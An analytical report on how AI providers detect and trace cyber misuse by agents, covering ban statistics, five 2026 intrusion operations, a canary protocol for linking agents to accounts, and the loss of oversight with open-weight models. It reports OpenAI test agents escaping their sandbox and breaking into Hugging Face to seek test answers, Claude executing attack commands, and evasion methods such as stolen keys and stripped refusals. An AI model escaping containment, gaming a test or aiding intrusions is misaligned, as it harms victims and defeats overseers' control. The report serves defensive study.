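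Guru and colleagues selected their 832 accounts from those that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, keeping only accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail to match with techniques listed in MITRE ATT&CK. The sample therefore leaves out misusers Anthropic didn't catch, as well as banned users whose records lacked that detail.

For each account, the researchers summarized the activity, extracted the techniques and calculated the 0–100 risk score, which puts actors in low, medium, high or critical tiers. The score is based partly on Anthropic's safety classifiers. Automated safeguards also helped find the accounts, so a better classifier could change which actors are in the sample and how high they score.

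The share of actors at medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues interpret this as a real shift towards riskier activity but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. That is plausible because the second period began around September 2025, when Anthropic discovered GTG-1002, and the company improved its cyber classifiers soon afterwards.

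For that improvement to explain the whole rise, Anthropic would have had to become about 2.5 times better at catching riskier actors relative to low-risk ones, because there were about 0.50 riskier actors for every low-risk one in the first half and about 1.28 in the second. That is a large improvement for six months, so some of the rise is probably real. But the rising share doesn't establish the study's further claim that the number of such actors is growing, because their share can rise even if their number falls.

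Four in five of the actors used Claude Code. The study does not give the share of lawful customers who use it, so a provider cannot tell from this figure whether using Claude Code is a sign of misuse. The study also found that risk did not differ by interface, but only about 166 actors did not use Claude Code, so some of the groups compared may have been too small to reveal a moderate difference.

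The number of techniques an actor used had a correlation of 0.27 with the risk score, and technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score. Each measure therefore accounts for only 7 or 8 percent of the variation in risk. This finding helps investigators who have to rank accounts they already know are malicious. The number of attack techniques may still help them find malicious accounts among ordinary customers, most of whom presumably use none.

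The study also found that attackers used Claude mostly for preparation. For example, 69% used it to develop tools such as malware, but only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. But the researchers could see only what people did with Claude. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that the adversaries OpenAI caught typically planned their schemes with ChatGPT and carried them out with other models. An attacker who switched to another model after breaking in would look in Anthropic's records like one who never got that far.

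### Five operations from September 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes fewer operations in much more detail. It covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones. In five of them, agents did much of the work of breaking into systems or stealing data:

| Group | Targets | What ran without close supervision | Known duration | Harm before disruption |
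|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, suspected Russian state espionage | More than 20 organisations, mainly government, defence and diplomatic bodies in Ukraine and Europe | Agents rebuilt malware that security products had detected; a person made each targeting decision | Not stated | Theft of mail from at least eight organisations and over 300,000 national identity records |
| GTG-10007, Chinese-speaking espionage group | About 50 organisations, including several governments | Vulnerability research and the collection of public documents | Not stated | Theft of student data and citizens' records; access to a retailer's live systems |
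| GTG-50014, suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Software companies, an airline, an energy company and others | Nearly all the work in one large data theft | About three weeks on one stolen key; total not stated | Theft of over a terabyte from one company, including millions of payment card records |
| GTG-50020, Russian-speaking criminal | Hotel booking and financial platforms, then about 30 AI companies | Some tests and break-in attempts against live systems | About four days for the attacks on AI companies; total not stated | Theft of about 26 gigabytes from one victim and of several providers' API keys from another |
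| GTG-50029, lone French-speaking hacktivist | 42 organisations connected with European politics | Agents directed other agents that surveyed targets and reviewed code | A month on stolen keys | Access to at least 14 targets; theft of party members' and donors' records |

Anthropic does not say how much time passed between the first malicious request and the first alert in any of these operations. The three weeks and the month are how long attackers used legitimate customers' keys, and Anthropic does not explain what ended either period. Its own systems may have raised an alarm, or a customer may have noticed the bill and cancelled the key.

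One GTG-50014 intrusion went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. An investigator who took a day to review the first alert would have been too late to prevent the takeover.

How quickly someone notices a stolen key may depend partly on how many requests are made with it. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes a network of hijacked machines that made millions of calls to language models with leaked credentials. The network lasted about 24 hours before the credentials stopped working. GTG-50029 instead spread its requests over several stolen keys so that they blended in with the owners' traffic.

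The operations in published cases are also likely to be shorter than operations overall, because reports leave out those that no one has noticed, such as one in which an attacker has been using a model for a year.

The most autonomous operations were not always the most harmful. Anthropic notes that people directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. A provider that judged its detection only by how many unattended agents it caught would overlook some of its worst failures.

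Anthropic says it disrupted the activity in every case, but disruption doesn't always stop the harm. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a consultant in Mali who used Claude to build a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on local models, so banning the consultant's account did not affect it.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards against hacking. This is encouraging, but Fable 5 came out in June, so it was available for less than three months of the period covered. Anthropic would also have found nothing if its systems had failed to detect misuse of those models.

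### How the operations came to light

Anthropic doesn't say how it discovered any of the five groups. It says more about how it found the influence operations in the same report. A tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian activity, led Anthropic to an account producing pro-Russian material for a radio station in the Central African Republic. Anthropic's own investigators found a man in Bangladesh who had rotated through 29 accounts to generate fake news.

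Outsiders have also uncovered serious intrusions. In February 2026 the Israeli security company Gambit Security reported that a hacker had used Claude to steal data from the Mexican government. VPNCentral's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* states that the campaign lasted about seven weeks, from late December to mid-February. According to an article quoted in Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*, Claude at first warned the hacker about malicious intent but later ran thousands of commands on government networks. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts.

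OpenAI's part in the discovery is less clear. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that OpenAI had identified the hacker's attempts to use its models and said the models refused to help. OpenAI also thanked Gambit for contacting it, so either company could have noticed first. However, Chocron and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-4.1 among the tools used in the attack.

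The Mexican case happened during the period covered by Anthropic's September report, but the report does not include it among the cyber operations it describes. The report therefore leaves out at least one serious case that Anthropic knew about.

A second discovery happened because an attacker accidentally left his logs on a compromised server, whose operator found them and passed them on (*How a Non-Expert Hacker Compromised 14 Companies Using Claude and Codex*). Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) reports that researchers at OALABS recovered more than 1,000 sessions with Claude Code and Codex from the server. The attacker often gave vague instructions and let Claude work out the rest.

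The case gives outsiders a rare view of misuse that a provider did not select for publication. Anthropic and OpenAI may still have detected the attacker, since providers ban many accounts without publishing anything. Cases found this way are also biased toward careless attackers, because a more careful one would have deleted the logs.

### How other providers' reports differ

Google can find operations that used other companies' models because Google Threat Intelligence Group draws on its own research and the work of Mandiant, a Google business that investigates break-ins for victims, as well as activity in Gemini. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes one Mandiant case. An attacker took over an organisation's cloud systems and used agents to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of other parties' login details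 in under six hours. Mandiant investigates after a compromise, so harm has already occurred in its cases.

In another case from the same article, Google intervened at an earlier stage. A Chinese-linked espionage group used Gemini to design an automated framework for breaking into systems. Google disabled the accounts and other assets associated with the work while the group was still trying to build the framework. This is good evidence that a provider can sometimes act before an attack, although Google doesn't report how often it does this.

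In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported a more autonomous system, which it called exploit_agent. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) explains that the system studied newly released software fixes, worked out the weaknesses they repaired and attacked systems without waiting for a person. It used several leading hosted models as well as local ones. Google found it on a server the operators had left exposed, not through a model provider's logs, and by then the server already held data from victims.

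On 8 September, Google said it had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets. Two days later, Anthropic published a report describing how GTG-50020's agents attacked live systems without supervision. The companies may define full autonomy differently, since people still chose the targets in Anthropic's cases, or each may have seen operations that the other had not.

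Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) took a view similar to Google's in April, finding that a person was typically still in the loop. Microsoft's evidence also comes largely from victims. Its Digital Defense Report (2026) relies on security data from customers and partners, which can show an attack in progress but not necessarily which model determined the next step.

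OpenAI's 2026 reports contain much less about agents that break into systems. The February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), covers scams and influence operations. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts in detail but does not say how many accounts there were, how long they operated or how OpenAI found them. The October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covers a Russian and an Iranian campaign. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed*, OpenAI again did not disclose the number of accounts.

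The choice of cases is weak evidence of how often attackers use OpenAI's models. The server in the 14-company case held Codex sessions, and Google described another Chinese-linked group that sent its work to Claude, Gemini or Codex. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. That is about two a month, but the figure covers published cases rather than attempts.

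In July 2026, OpenAI's own models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards it uses in its products would have detected the activity. Recognizing a known intrusion is much easier than finding an unknown attacker in live traffic, because investigators who already know what happened can easily choose the right evidence.

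### What outsiders can check

Anthropic's September report includes indicators of compromise for several groups, which critics said were missing from its account of GTG-1002. Microsoft also lent the report some support in July, when it published its own findings on a method that GTG-20006 used to reach hotel guests through compromised Wi-Fi suppliers.

These sources can confirm that an attack took place, but not how much of it Claude carried out or how soon Anthropic noticed. Press coverage adds little independent evidence. For example, CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* in its opening summary attributes GTG-10007's exploit work to two Chinese undergraduates, but Anthropic said the students were only two of the group's operators.

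### Measuring what providers miss

The five groups in the September report could be five of six that used Claude in this way, or five of 500. Providers could narrow that range without publishing customers' conversations:

| What outsiders don't know | What would help answer it |
|---|---|
| How quickly providers detect an operation | Dates of the first malicious request, first alert and last ban |
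| How much harm detection prevents | Numbers of successful intrusions before and after the first alert |
| How cases enter the published record | Total cyber bans, the reasons for leaving cases out and the way investigators found each one |
| What share of operations providers miss | Comparison with cases found by outsiders, and blind tests |
| How many lawful users they mistake for attackers | Lawful accounts mixed into the blind tests, and reviews of randomly chosen bans |

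Providers could estimate their detection rate with little effort by comparing their cases with those found by outsiders. Suppose a provider finds 40 operations in a year and incident responders independently find 20 on the same provider's models. If the provider had already found eight of those 20, its detection rate would be about 40%, and the total number of operations would be about 100. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The result would probably overstate the provider's detection rate, because both sides are more likely to find careless attackers. Anthropic and OpenAI could start by stating whether they had flagged the accounts in the 14-company case before OALABS obtained the logs.

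Reading a random sample of accounts that no detector had flagged would be much less efficient. If one account in 10,000 is malicious, reviewers would have to read an average of 10,000 accounts to find one, which would be a major intrusion on customers' privacy.

In a blind test, an outside evaluator would run staged attacks against its own computers through accounts that the provider's investigators did not know about. Some attacks would use one account, others would use many, and some would use keys lent by cooperating customers. The evaluator would also run authorised security work that looked similar. A few senior staff would need to know, so that nobody reported a staged attack to the police. The evaluator could then measure how many attacks the provider caught and how far each had gone.

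Such a test would need a fair number of operations. If the provider caught 24 of 30, the measured detection rate would be 80%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 61% to 92%. Even if it caught all 30, the true miss rate could be nearly 10%. The result would also depend on how closely the staged attacks resembled real ones.

No regulator or outside evaluator is publicly known to have asked a provider for its miss rate or carried out this kind of test. Members of the House Committee on Homeland Security asked Anthropic why it had taken so long to detect GTG-1002, but they asked only about that campaign. The FBI's alert in November 2026 warned about ARTEX, an open-source agent framework that attackers had been using since at least August. The UK AI Security Institute has tested whether a determined user can get past OpenAI's safeguards, but that doesn't show whether OpenAI's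 investigators would notice a covert operation lasting weeks.

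## Tracing an agent from the people it harmed to an account

When outsiders discover an intrusion by an agent, they can see its actions but usually can't tell which account is running it, because only the provider can see the account. Chocron and colleagues use the term "agent attribution" for linking an agent's behaviour to the responsible account.

They argue that the usual ways of tracing an attacker do not lead to that account. A network address may lead only to a hosting company. A throwaway profile on the platform where the agent appeared has no visible link to the operator's account at a model provider. Investigators can tell from timing and vocabulary that an agent is present, but not which of a provider's millions of customers is running it. A court can order a provider to hand over records, but investigators first have to know which provider to name and roughly which session to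 ask for.

### How two companies found the same intrusion

The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 began while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. The company had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and had tried to keep the agents off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got out through flaws in a server that supplied them with software packages. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold answers to the test and got in with login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes an account in which the only customer content they reached was five datasets, apparently connected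 with the test and a similar one.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses language models to sort security alerts. Its staff removed the intruder, replaced the stolen credentials and reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes the attack in some detail, but the company did not know which model was behind it or whether the model was hosted or open-weight.

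OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that in late May an internal team noticed agents in a test exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same test, but the staff on call advised that it could continue. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it did not yet know that its own agents were responsible for the intrusion. It asked, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected its data.

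Two days later, an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI's network started the investigation that connected the two cases. The investigation led responders to an account on an outside storage service, where the agents had left files. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face. It had already replaced two of the same credentials during its own response, and had also found the storage account and the name of OpenAI's package server in its investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

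OpenAI linked its agents to the intrusion nine days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's systems, and it did so partly by luck. According to OpenAI, the activity that set off the alert was not part of the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. If the agents had not also attacked OpenAI's own network, the company might have taken longer to recognise its part in the intrusion. OpenAI also controlled the computers the agents ran on, so it could examine files it would not normally see if the agents belonged to a customer.

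Tracing can also start with the provider. In updates to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said its review had found that agents used exposed login details for four accounts on four other services during the incident. It said it would notify the services' owners directly.

### The canary protocol

The stolen credentials helped connect the investigations because the same rare text appeared in both companies' evidence. Chocron and colleagues propose creating such a match deliberately. An authorised body, such as a police agency, places a distinctive signal, called a canary, in material that the agent is likely to read. If the harness passes the material to a hosted model, the canary enters the provider's logs. The protocol has four steps:

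1. The authority studies the victim's report, chooses one or more canaries, places them where the agent will read them and records the time.
2. It asks participating providers whether they host the agent's model.
3. Each provider searches the sessions that were active around that time.
4. A provider that finds a match can warn the customer, restrict the account or, where the law allows, give the account details to the authority.

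The authority can sometimes reach the agent directly, for example by replying to a scam message. Otherwise, it has to predict where the agent will go next and leave the canary there, along with a way to record when the agent reads it. Predicting this is easier when an agent harasses the same person every day than when it chooses victims from a whole industry.

A lexical canary is a piece of text, such as a random string, a file name or a reference code, that the provider searches for by exact match. Suppose a badly configured agent checks a shop's prices millions of times an hour. The authority could have the shop add a random code to its next reply, and the provider could find the session that received it and warn the agent's owner. A passage the agent has already read can also serve as a canary if it is long enough to be unique, so a victim's existing records might be enough to trace the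 agent.

A semantic canary is a feature of meaning or style, such as a topic, a manner of speaking or a type of page layout. The provider uses a classifier to find it, so the canary can survive changes in wording. Many unrelated sessions will share any one feature, so the authority draws *k* canaries at random from a longer list, and the provider counts a session as a match only if it finds at least *m* of them. If the classifier finds each canary in an unrelated session with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance of a false match is

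P(false match) = Σ C(*k*, *i*) *q*ⁱ(1 − *q*)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, for *i* from *m* to *k*

where C(*k*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* canaries from *k*. In the researchers' chat tests, the classifier could find an average of 91% of the canaries with a 5% false-positive rate for each. With five canaries, a rule that required only one would wrongly match 23% of unrelated sessions. Requiring three would cut this to 0.12% and still find 99.4% of the right sessions.

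This calculation assumes that features are independent, but real features such as a formal tone and appeals to authority tend to occur together. With 20 canaries and a threshold of seven, it predicts a false match in about one in 30,000 unrelated sessions. The measured rate was about one in 100, though the researchers may have set the classifier differently for that test.

### What the experiments found

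Chocron and colleagues tested three kinds of agent on simulated logs. A language model generated chats and forum threads for 42 scenarios, half of them malicious. For agents that read websites, the researchers added canaries to pages from a sample of 10,000 real web pages. For hacking agents, they built 15 practice websites and had a small open-weight model try to break into them.

In the chats, the search found nearly every lexical canary, with almost no false matches, when the text reached the model unchanged. When the operator interfered, it found only about 20%. Semantic canaries were much more robust:

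| Test | Canaries needed for a match | Sessions found without interference | Sessions found with interference | Unrelated sessions matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 7 of 20 | About 100% | Over 97% | About 1% |
| Web pages | 3 of 5 | Nearly 100% | 82% | None of about 7,000 |
| Hacking exercises | 1 of 5 | 100% | 100% | Near zero |
| Hacking exercises, revised paper | 5 of 7 | 100% | 84% to 97% | 3.8% |

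In the revised test, the search did worst against an operator who knew the whole list of possible canaries but not which ones the authority had chosen. The researchers acknowledge they picked the detector's setting after seeing the results, so these figures may be somewhat optimistic.

False matches would be a serious problem on a large service. If 100,000 sessions were active in the search window (an invented figure), a rate of 1% would produce about 1,000 false matches, and a rate of 3.8% would produce 3,800. Even the web result is compatible with a true rate of about 0.04%, or 43 false matches. Chocron and colleagues want the provider to rank the matches and have people review a short list before acting, but semantic canaries might produce too many matches for a short list.

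Random lexical canaries largely avoid this problem. Those in the hacking tests contained 122 random bits, so a chance repetition is extremely unlikely. But the provider could still find the canary in the session of someone who wasn't running the agent. Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, then switched to an open-weight model when the providers' safeguards blocked them. If their logs had contained a canary, a search covering that period could have led to Hugging Face's own account.

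The researchers also argue that an operator can't suppress canaries without harming the agent's work, because the agent needs some of the text that contains them. In one test of lexical canaries, interference cut the agent's success from 23 of 45 attempts to 4. The evidence is weaker for semantic canaries, where interference lowered the success rate from 42% to 31%, a difference that could easily be chance in so few attempts. In the revised tests, success ranged from 21% to 50% even without interference, depending on the number of canaries. Interference might also harm a more capable agent less than it harmed the small model.

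Searching for exact text should be practical. In tests on 2,000 to 13,000 sessions, search time rose in proportion to the number of sessions, and searching stored tokens was about twice as fast as searching characters. A provider can also divide the work among many machines. The tests did not measure semantic search, which requires the provider to run a classifier and keep the necessary data throughout the search window.

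Chocron and colleagues note that they tested few model families and did not fully test canaries left for an agent to find later. They also traced one session at a time, while a real operation may use many. METR (2026), a research organisation that investigated the Hugging Face incident with Redwood Research, counted about 700 agents in the attack, so a single match would have identified only one of them.

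### When a search could fail or do harm

The protocol works only for hosted models, and only if the provider still has the text. Zero data retention would therefore prevent it from tracing agents to many business customers' accounts. The authority also has to act while the agent is active, unless the victim's records already contain something distinctive. The agents broke into Hugging Face over a weekend, which would have left little time to find an authority and prepare canaries.

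Finding the right provider to ask may be even harder. Hugging Face would have had to send a request to every company that might host the model, and each request would have revealed the investigation to another company. OpenAI would have found nothing if it had searched only its customers' traffic, because the agents belonged to an internal test. For a model on Amazon Bedrock, the authority would need to ask AWS rather than the model's maker. If an operator splits the work among several models, only the provider whose model reads the canary can find it.

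A correct match identifies an account, which may not belong to the culprit. GTG-50029 used stolen keys, so a search could have led to the keys' owners. A reseller's account may serve many unrelated people. Chocron and colleagues add that someone can hijack a lawful customer's agent by hiding instructions in a web page. In each case, the account holder may be able to help investigators, but an automatic ban would punish the wrong person.

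A government could use the same search for surveillance by putting an unusual phrase on a banned news site and asking providers which accounts had read it through an AI assistant. Chocron and colleagues would accept requests only from registered authorities, authenticate each one and keep it open to audit. These rules would keep out impostors, but a registered authority could still misuse its position unless someone independent reviewed its requests. Semantic searches are more intrusive because a classifier has to examine every session in the window for the chosen features. The researchers' list of features for web pages includes religious and medical content.

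### Identifiers and shared evidence

Agents could instead carry identification, so that a website knows who is responsible before anything goes wrong. Web Bot Auth, which the Internet Engineering Task Force is still developing, lets a website confirm which company provides an agent by checking a digital signature. Biometric Update's *AWS, Seon and Authsignal introduce new tools to identify, authenticate AI agents* points out that the signature does not show whether the user authorised a particular action. Another protocol, x401, is meant to supply that proof. It lets a service ask for evidence of who is behind an agent and what that person has allowed it to do, according to Help Net Security's *Proof’s x401 establishes an open protocol for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026).

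Governments are also interested in identifying agents. China has announced a unified identity system for them, and Estonia plans to give them digital identities, according to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) received about 650 responses to a paper on the subject in February. NIST is starting with baseline requirements, such as how to distinguish agents from people, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*.

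Everyday practice is much less advanced. Biometric Update's *Who verifies the verifier?* cites a survey of more than 1,600 technical leaders in which 46% still used shared API keys to authenticate agents. It also cites a test in which about 80% of websites let through agents with false identities. Both figures come from companies that sell products in this market, so they may exaggerate the problem. AWS has begun a preview that lets an organisation tell its own agents apart, but it does not identify agents from outside the organisation.

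Identification can also reduce users' privacy. Biometric Update's *Indicio* describes the objections of Indicio, a company that sells digital credentials. It argues that an agent that shows the same key everywhere lets websites track its user, and that whoever runs a central register can see every transaction the register checks. Indicio has a commercial reason to criticise these alternatives, but the risks are real. Criminals also have little reason to register, and a thief can use someone else's registered agent, so identifiers would help most with honest operators whose agents make mistakes.

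Companies already share indicators, as Anthropic did after the GTG-1002 campaign. Comparing indicators also connected the two investigations of the Hugging Face intrusion, but by then OpenAI had learned of it from Hugging Face's public disclosure and knew whom to contact.

Smaller victims may have only a regulator to turn to. Biometric Update's *Agents are going rogue* reports that in September, Spain's data protection agency announced its first notification of a personal data breach allegedly carried out by an AI agent using a known language model. Such an agency could act as the authority in the canary protocol, but no provider appears to have announced a way for agencies to request a search.

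## Why the provider's view disappears with open weights

A provider can notice an attack or search for a canary only while the agent's requests pass through its servers. When an operator downloads an open-weight model and runs it privately, the requests no longer reach the provider. The operator can keep the rest of the agent the same, because harnesses such as Codex also work with other models. Anthropic found that several of the operations it disrupted in 2026 ran on public attack frameworks or programs derived from them.

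Suppose the developer with the broken calendar program switches to a downloaded model. The same five requests now go to another program on the developer's own computer, so nobody else has a record of the task.

### What becomes of each control

How much control remains depends on who runs the downloaded model:

| Control | On the user's own machine | On rented computers | Through an inference company |
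|---|---|---|---|
| Log of requests | Only if the user keeps one | Only if the user keeps one | The company can keep one |
| Account | None | An account for the machines, not the model | An account for the model |
| Classifiers | Only if the user installs them | Only if the user installs them | The company can run them |
| Suspension | Nobody can suspend the user | The owner can stop the machines, but the user can keep a copy of the model | The company can end access, but the user can get the same model elsewhere |
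| Later update or withdrawal | The user can keep the old version | The user can keep the old version | The company can change its version, but not other copies |

In mid-2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared open and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The paper explains that monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access to the model, so nobody can apply them to every user once the weights are public.

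People who run a model privately can still monitor it. According to eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI*, an organisation that runs Zhipu's open-weight model GLM-5.2 has to handle logging, monitoring and access controls itself. A bank can do this for its employees, but a criminal working alone has no reason to.

### Why a release cannot be reversed

Weights are files that anyone can copy. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes in 96 parts, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. At one gigabit per second, the download takes about three and a half hours. If Moonshot later deleted the files, everyone who had downloaded them would still have a working model and could pass it on.

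A provider can withdraw a hosted model from everyone. When AWS removed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from Bedrock in June, no customer had a copy to keep using. A provider can also correct a weakness for all its users at once, as Anthropic did with a stricter classifier for Fable 5. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version but can't make anyone install it. AISI also sees a benefit in this permanence, because a business can build on a model that no provider can change or discontinue.

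A licence doesn't restore the lost control. According to TIME's *The Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models Might Be Shrinking*, people who downloaded Meta's Llama models in 2024 had to accept a policy against military and other harmful uses, but Meta had little means of enforcing it. The legal basis is also uncertain. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, which summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that legal opinion is divided on whether copyright covers weights. A licence may still influence a company that doesn't want to be sued, but it doesn't let the developer see who is running the model or why.

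Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and users download this training along with the weights. AISI warns that someone with the weights can often undo it easily. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.2's successor. Simple techniques got round its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) adds that the researchers altered the weights to weaken the refusals, and the model still performed most of its normal tasks.

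Anthropic is not a neutral tester, because it competes with Zhipu and has accused the company of distilling Claude. But other organisations reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.2. The non-profit SaferAI found that the model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in its test, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits.

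Even if a model usually refused harmful requests, its refusals would not replace monitoring, because nobody would count the failed attempts. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request nine times out of ten, and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of getting at least one answer. A provider that counts violations might notice those attempts, but someone with a private copy can make them using only some computing time.

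### One model, three ways to run it

The main obstacle to running a leading model on one's own machine is hardware. Kimi K3 needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 processors, according to Tom's Hardware. According to Mozilla figures in the same article, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single processor scores 23 points below. Someone with modest hardware can therefore escape a provider's monitoring completely, but only by using a much weaker model. This limit is temporary for any given level of ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models within about a year.

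An operator who can't buy large machines can rent them. The cloud company knows who pays, how many processors the customer uses and where the machines send data. It normally doesn't read the data the customer's software processes, so it doesn't see prompts or tool calls. It may not see the attack either, because the harness can run somewhere else. The rented machines then communicate only with the harness, and a victim's complaint will go to another company.

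Attackers already rent ordinary servers. Anthropic reports that one GTG-50014 operator used ten AWS machines to run software that searched for exposed credentials. A cloud company that learns of such activity can shut the machines down, but an attacker running an open-weight model can then load the same weights and saved records onto machines elsewhere and continue.

Inference companies run open-weight models on their own computers and sell access to them. Chocron and colleagues give Fireworks AI and OpenRouter as examples and point out that each request belongs to an account, as with a closed model. A company that keeps the text could therefore investigate an operation or search for a canary. Much open-weight use passes through such services. Mozilla counted eight open-weight models among the ten that processed the most text on OpenRouter in August 2026.

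What these companies look for in practice is much less clear. AWS runs automated abuse detection on Bedrock, which offers both open-weight and closed models, and OpenRouter can block individual users whom its customers label. But specialist inference companies do not appear to publish threat reports or ban figures comparable to Anthropic's, so outsiders can't tell whether those companies would notice an attack made of harmless-looking requests.

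Bans by inference companies that host open-weight models are also weaker, because a banned operator can buy access to the same model from a competitor, where the existing prompts should work with little change. An operator banned by Anthropic, by contrast, must obtain another Claude account or adapt to a different model. Competition also gives inference companies a reason to monitor lightly, since lawful customers who value privacy can switch just as easily.

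### Documented misuse

One of the best-known early cases involved a hosted copy of an open-weight model. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, found malware called LAMEHUG in a phishing campaign against government bodies. CERT-UA linked the malware to the Russian group APT28 with moderate confidence, according to Security Affairs' *LameHug*. MITRE ATT&CK records that LAMEHUG used Hugging Face's API to query one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The model returned one-line Windows commands, which the malware ran to collect documents and information about the computer.

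Hugging Face could therefore have seen the requests. LAMEHUG generated its commands from written descriptions, so a provider that knew the wording could have searched for other infected computers. But CERT-UA discovered the malware through the phishing campaign.

A month later, the security company ESET announced PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. Infosecurity Magazine reports that PromptLock wrote malicious scripts using gpt-oss:20b, an open-weight OpenAI model running locally. ESET had not seen it in a real attack. Two days after the announcement, ESET learned that PromptLock was a research prototype from New York University, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. The case shows that AI-powered ransomware can work without a hosted model, but not that criminals were using it that way.

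Cases of people running models privately appeared in 2026. The Russian-speaking operators of exploit_agent used local models alongside hosted ones, and the consultant in Mali ran his finished surveillance system on local models. In October, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) described an agent that takes over AI models other people have left exposed, then uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. If the exposed model runs on its owner's server, no provider can ban the attacker. Only the owner can cut off access, and the owner may not know that anyone else is using the model.

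Private use of open-weight models does not appear in any provider's logs, and victims may not be able to identify the model, so the small number of confirmed cases is poor evidence that such use is rare.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Attackers who want to avoid a provider usually have to accept a less capable model. Researchers measure the gap by how long ago the best closed models performed equally well. AISI and Epoch AI have made estimates, and others appear in press reports, from CAISI (The Decoder, *China is falling behind in the AI race*), Mozilla (Tom's Hardware), and the engineer Sebastian Raschka (HeadTopics, *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*).

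| Date in 2026 | Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | The Decoder, on CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five areas, including hacking | About 8 months |
| May | Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months on average |
| July | AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on hacking tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| September | Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | 4.4 months |
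| October | Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 on hacking tests | 6 to 7 months |
| December | HeadTopics, on Raschka | General ability on the day of release | Mostly 2 to 6 months |

AISI had measured a gap in hacking ability of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has narrowed on AISI's tests. Epoch AI's October figure comes from different tests and does not show that the gap has widened again. About half a year is a reasonable estimate of the lag in hacking ability.

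Any single estimate of how far open models lag behind closed ones warrants caution, because the result depends heavily on the method. According to a 2024 TIME report, Epoch AI calculated that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. Raschka puts the same model only 71 days behind the closed models.

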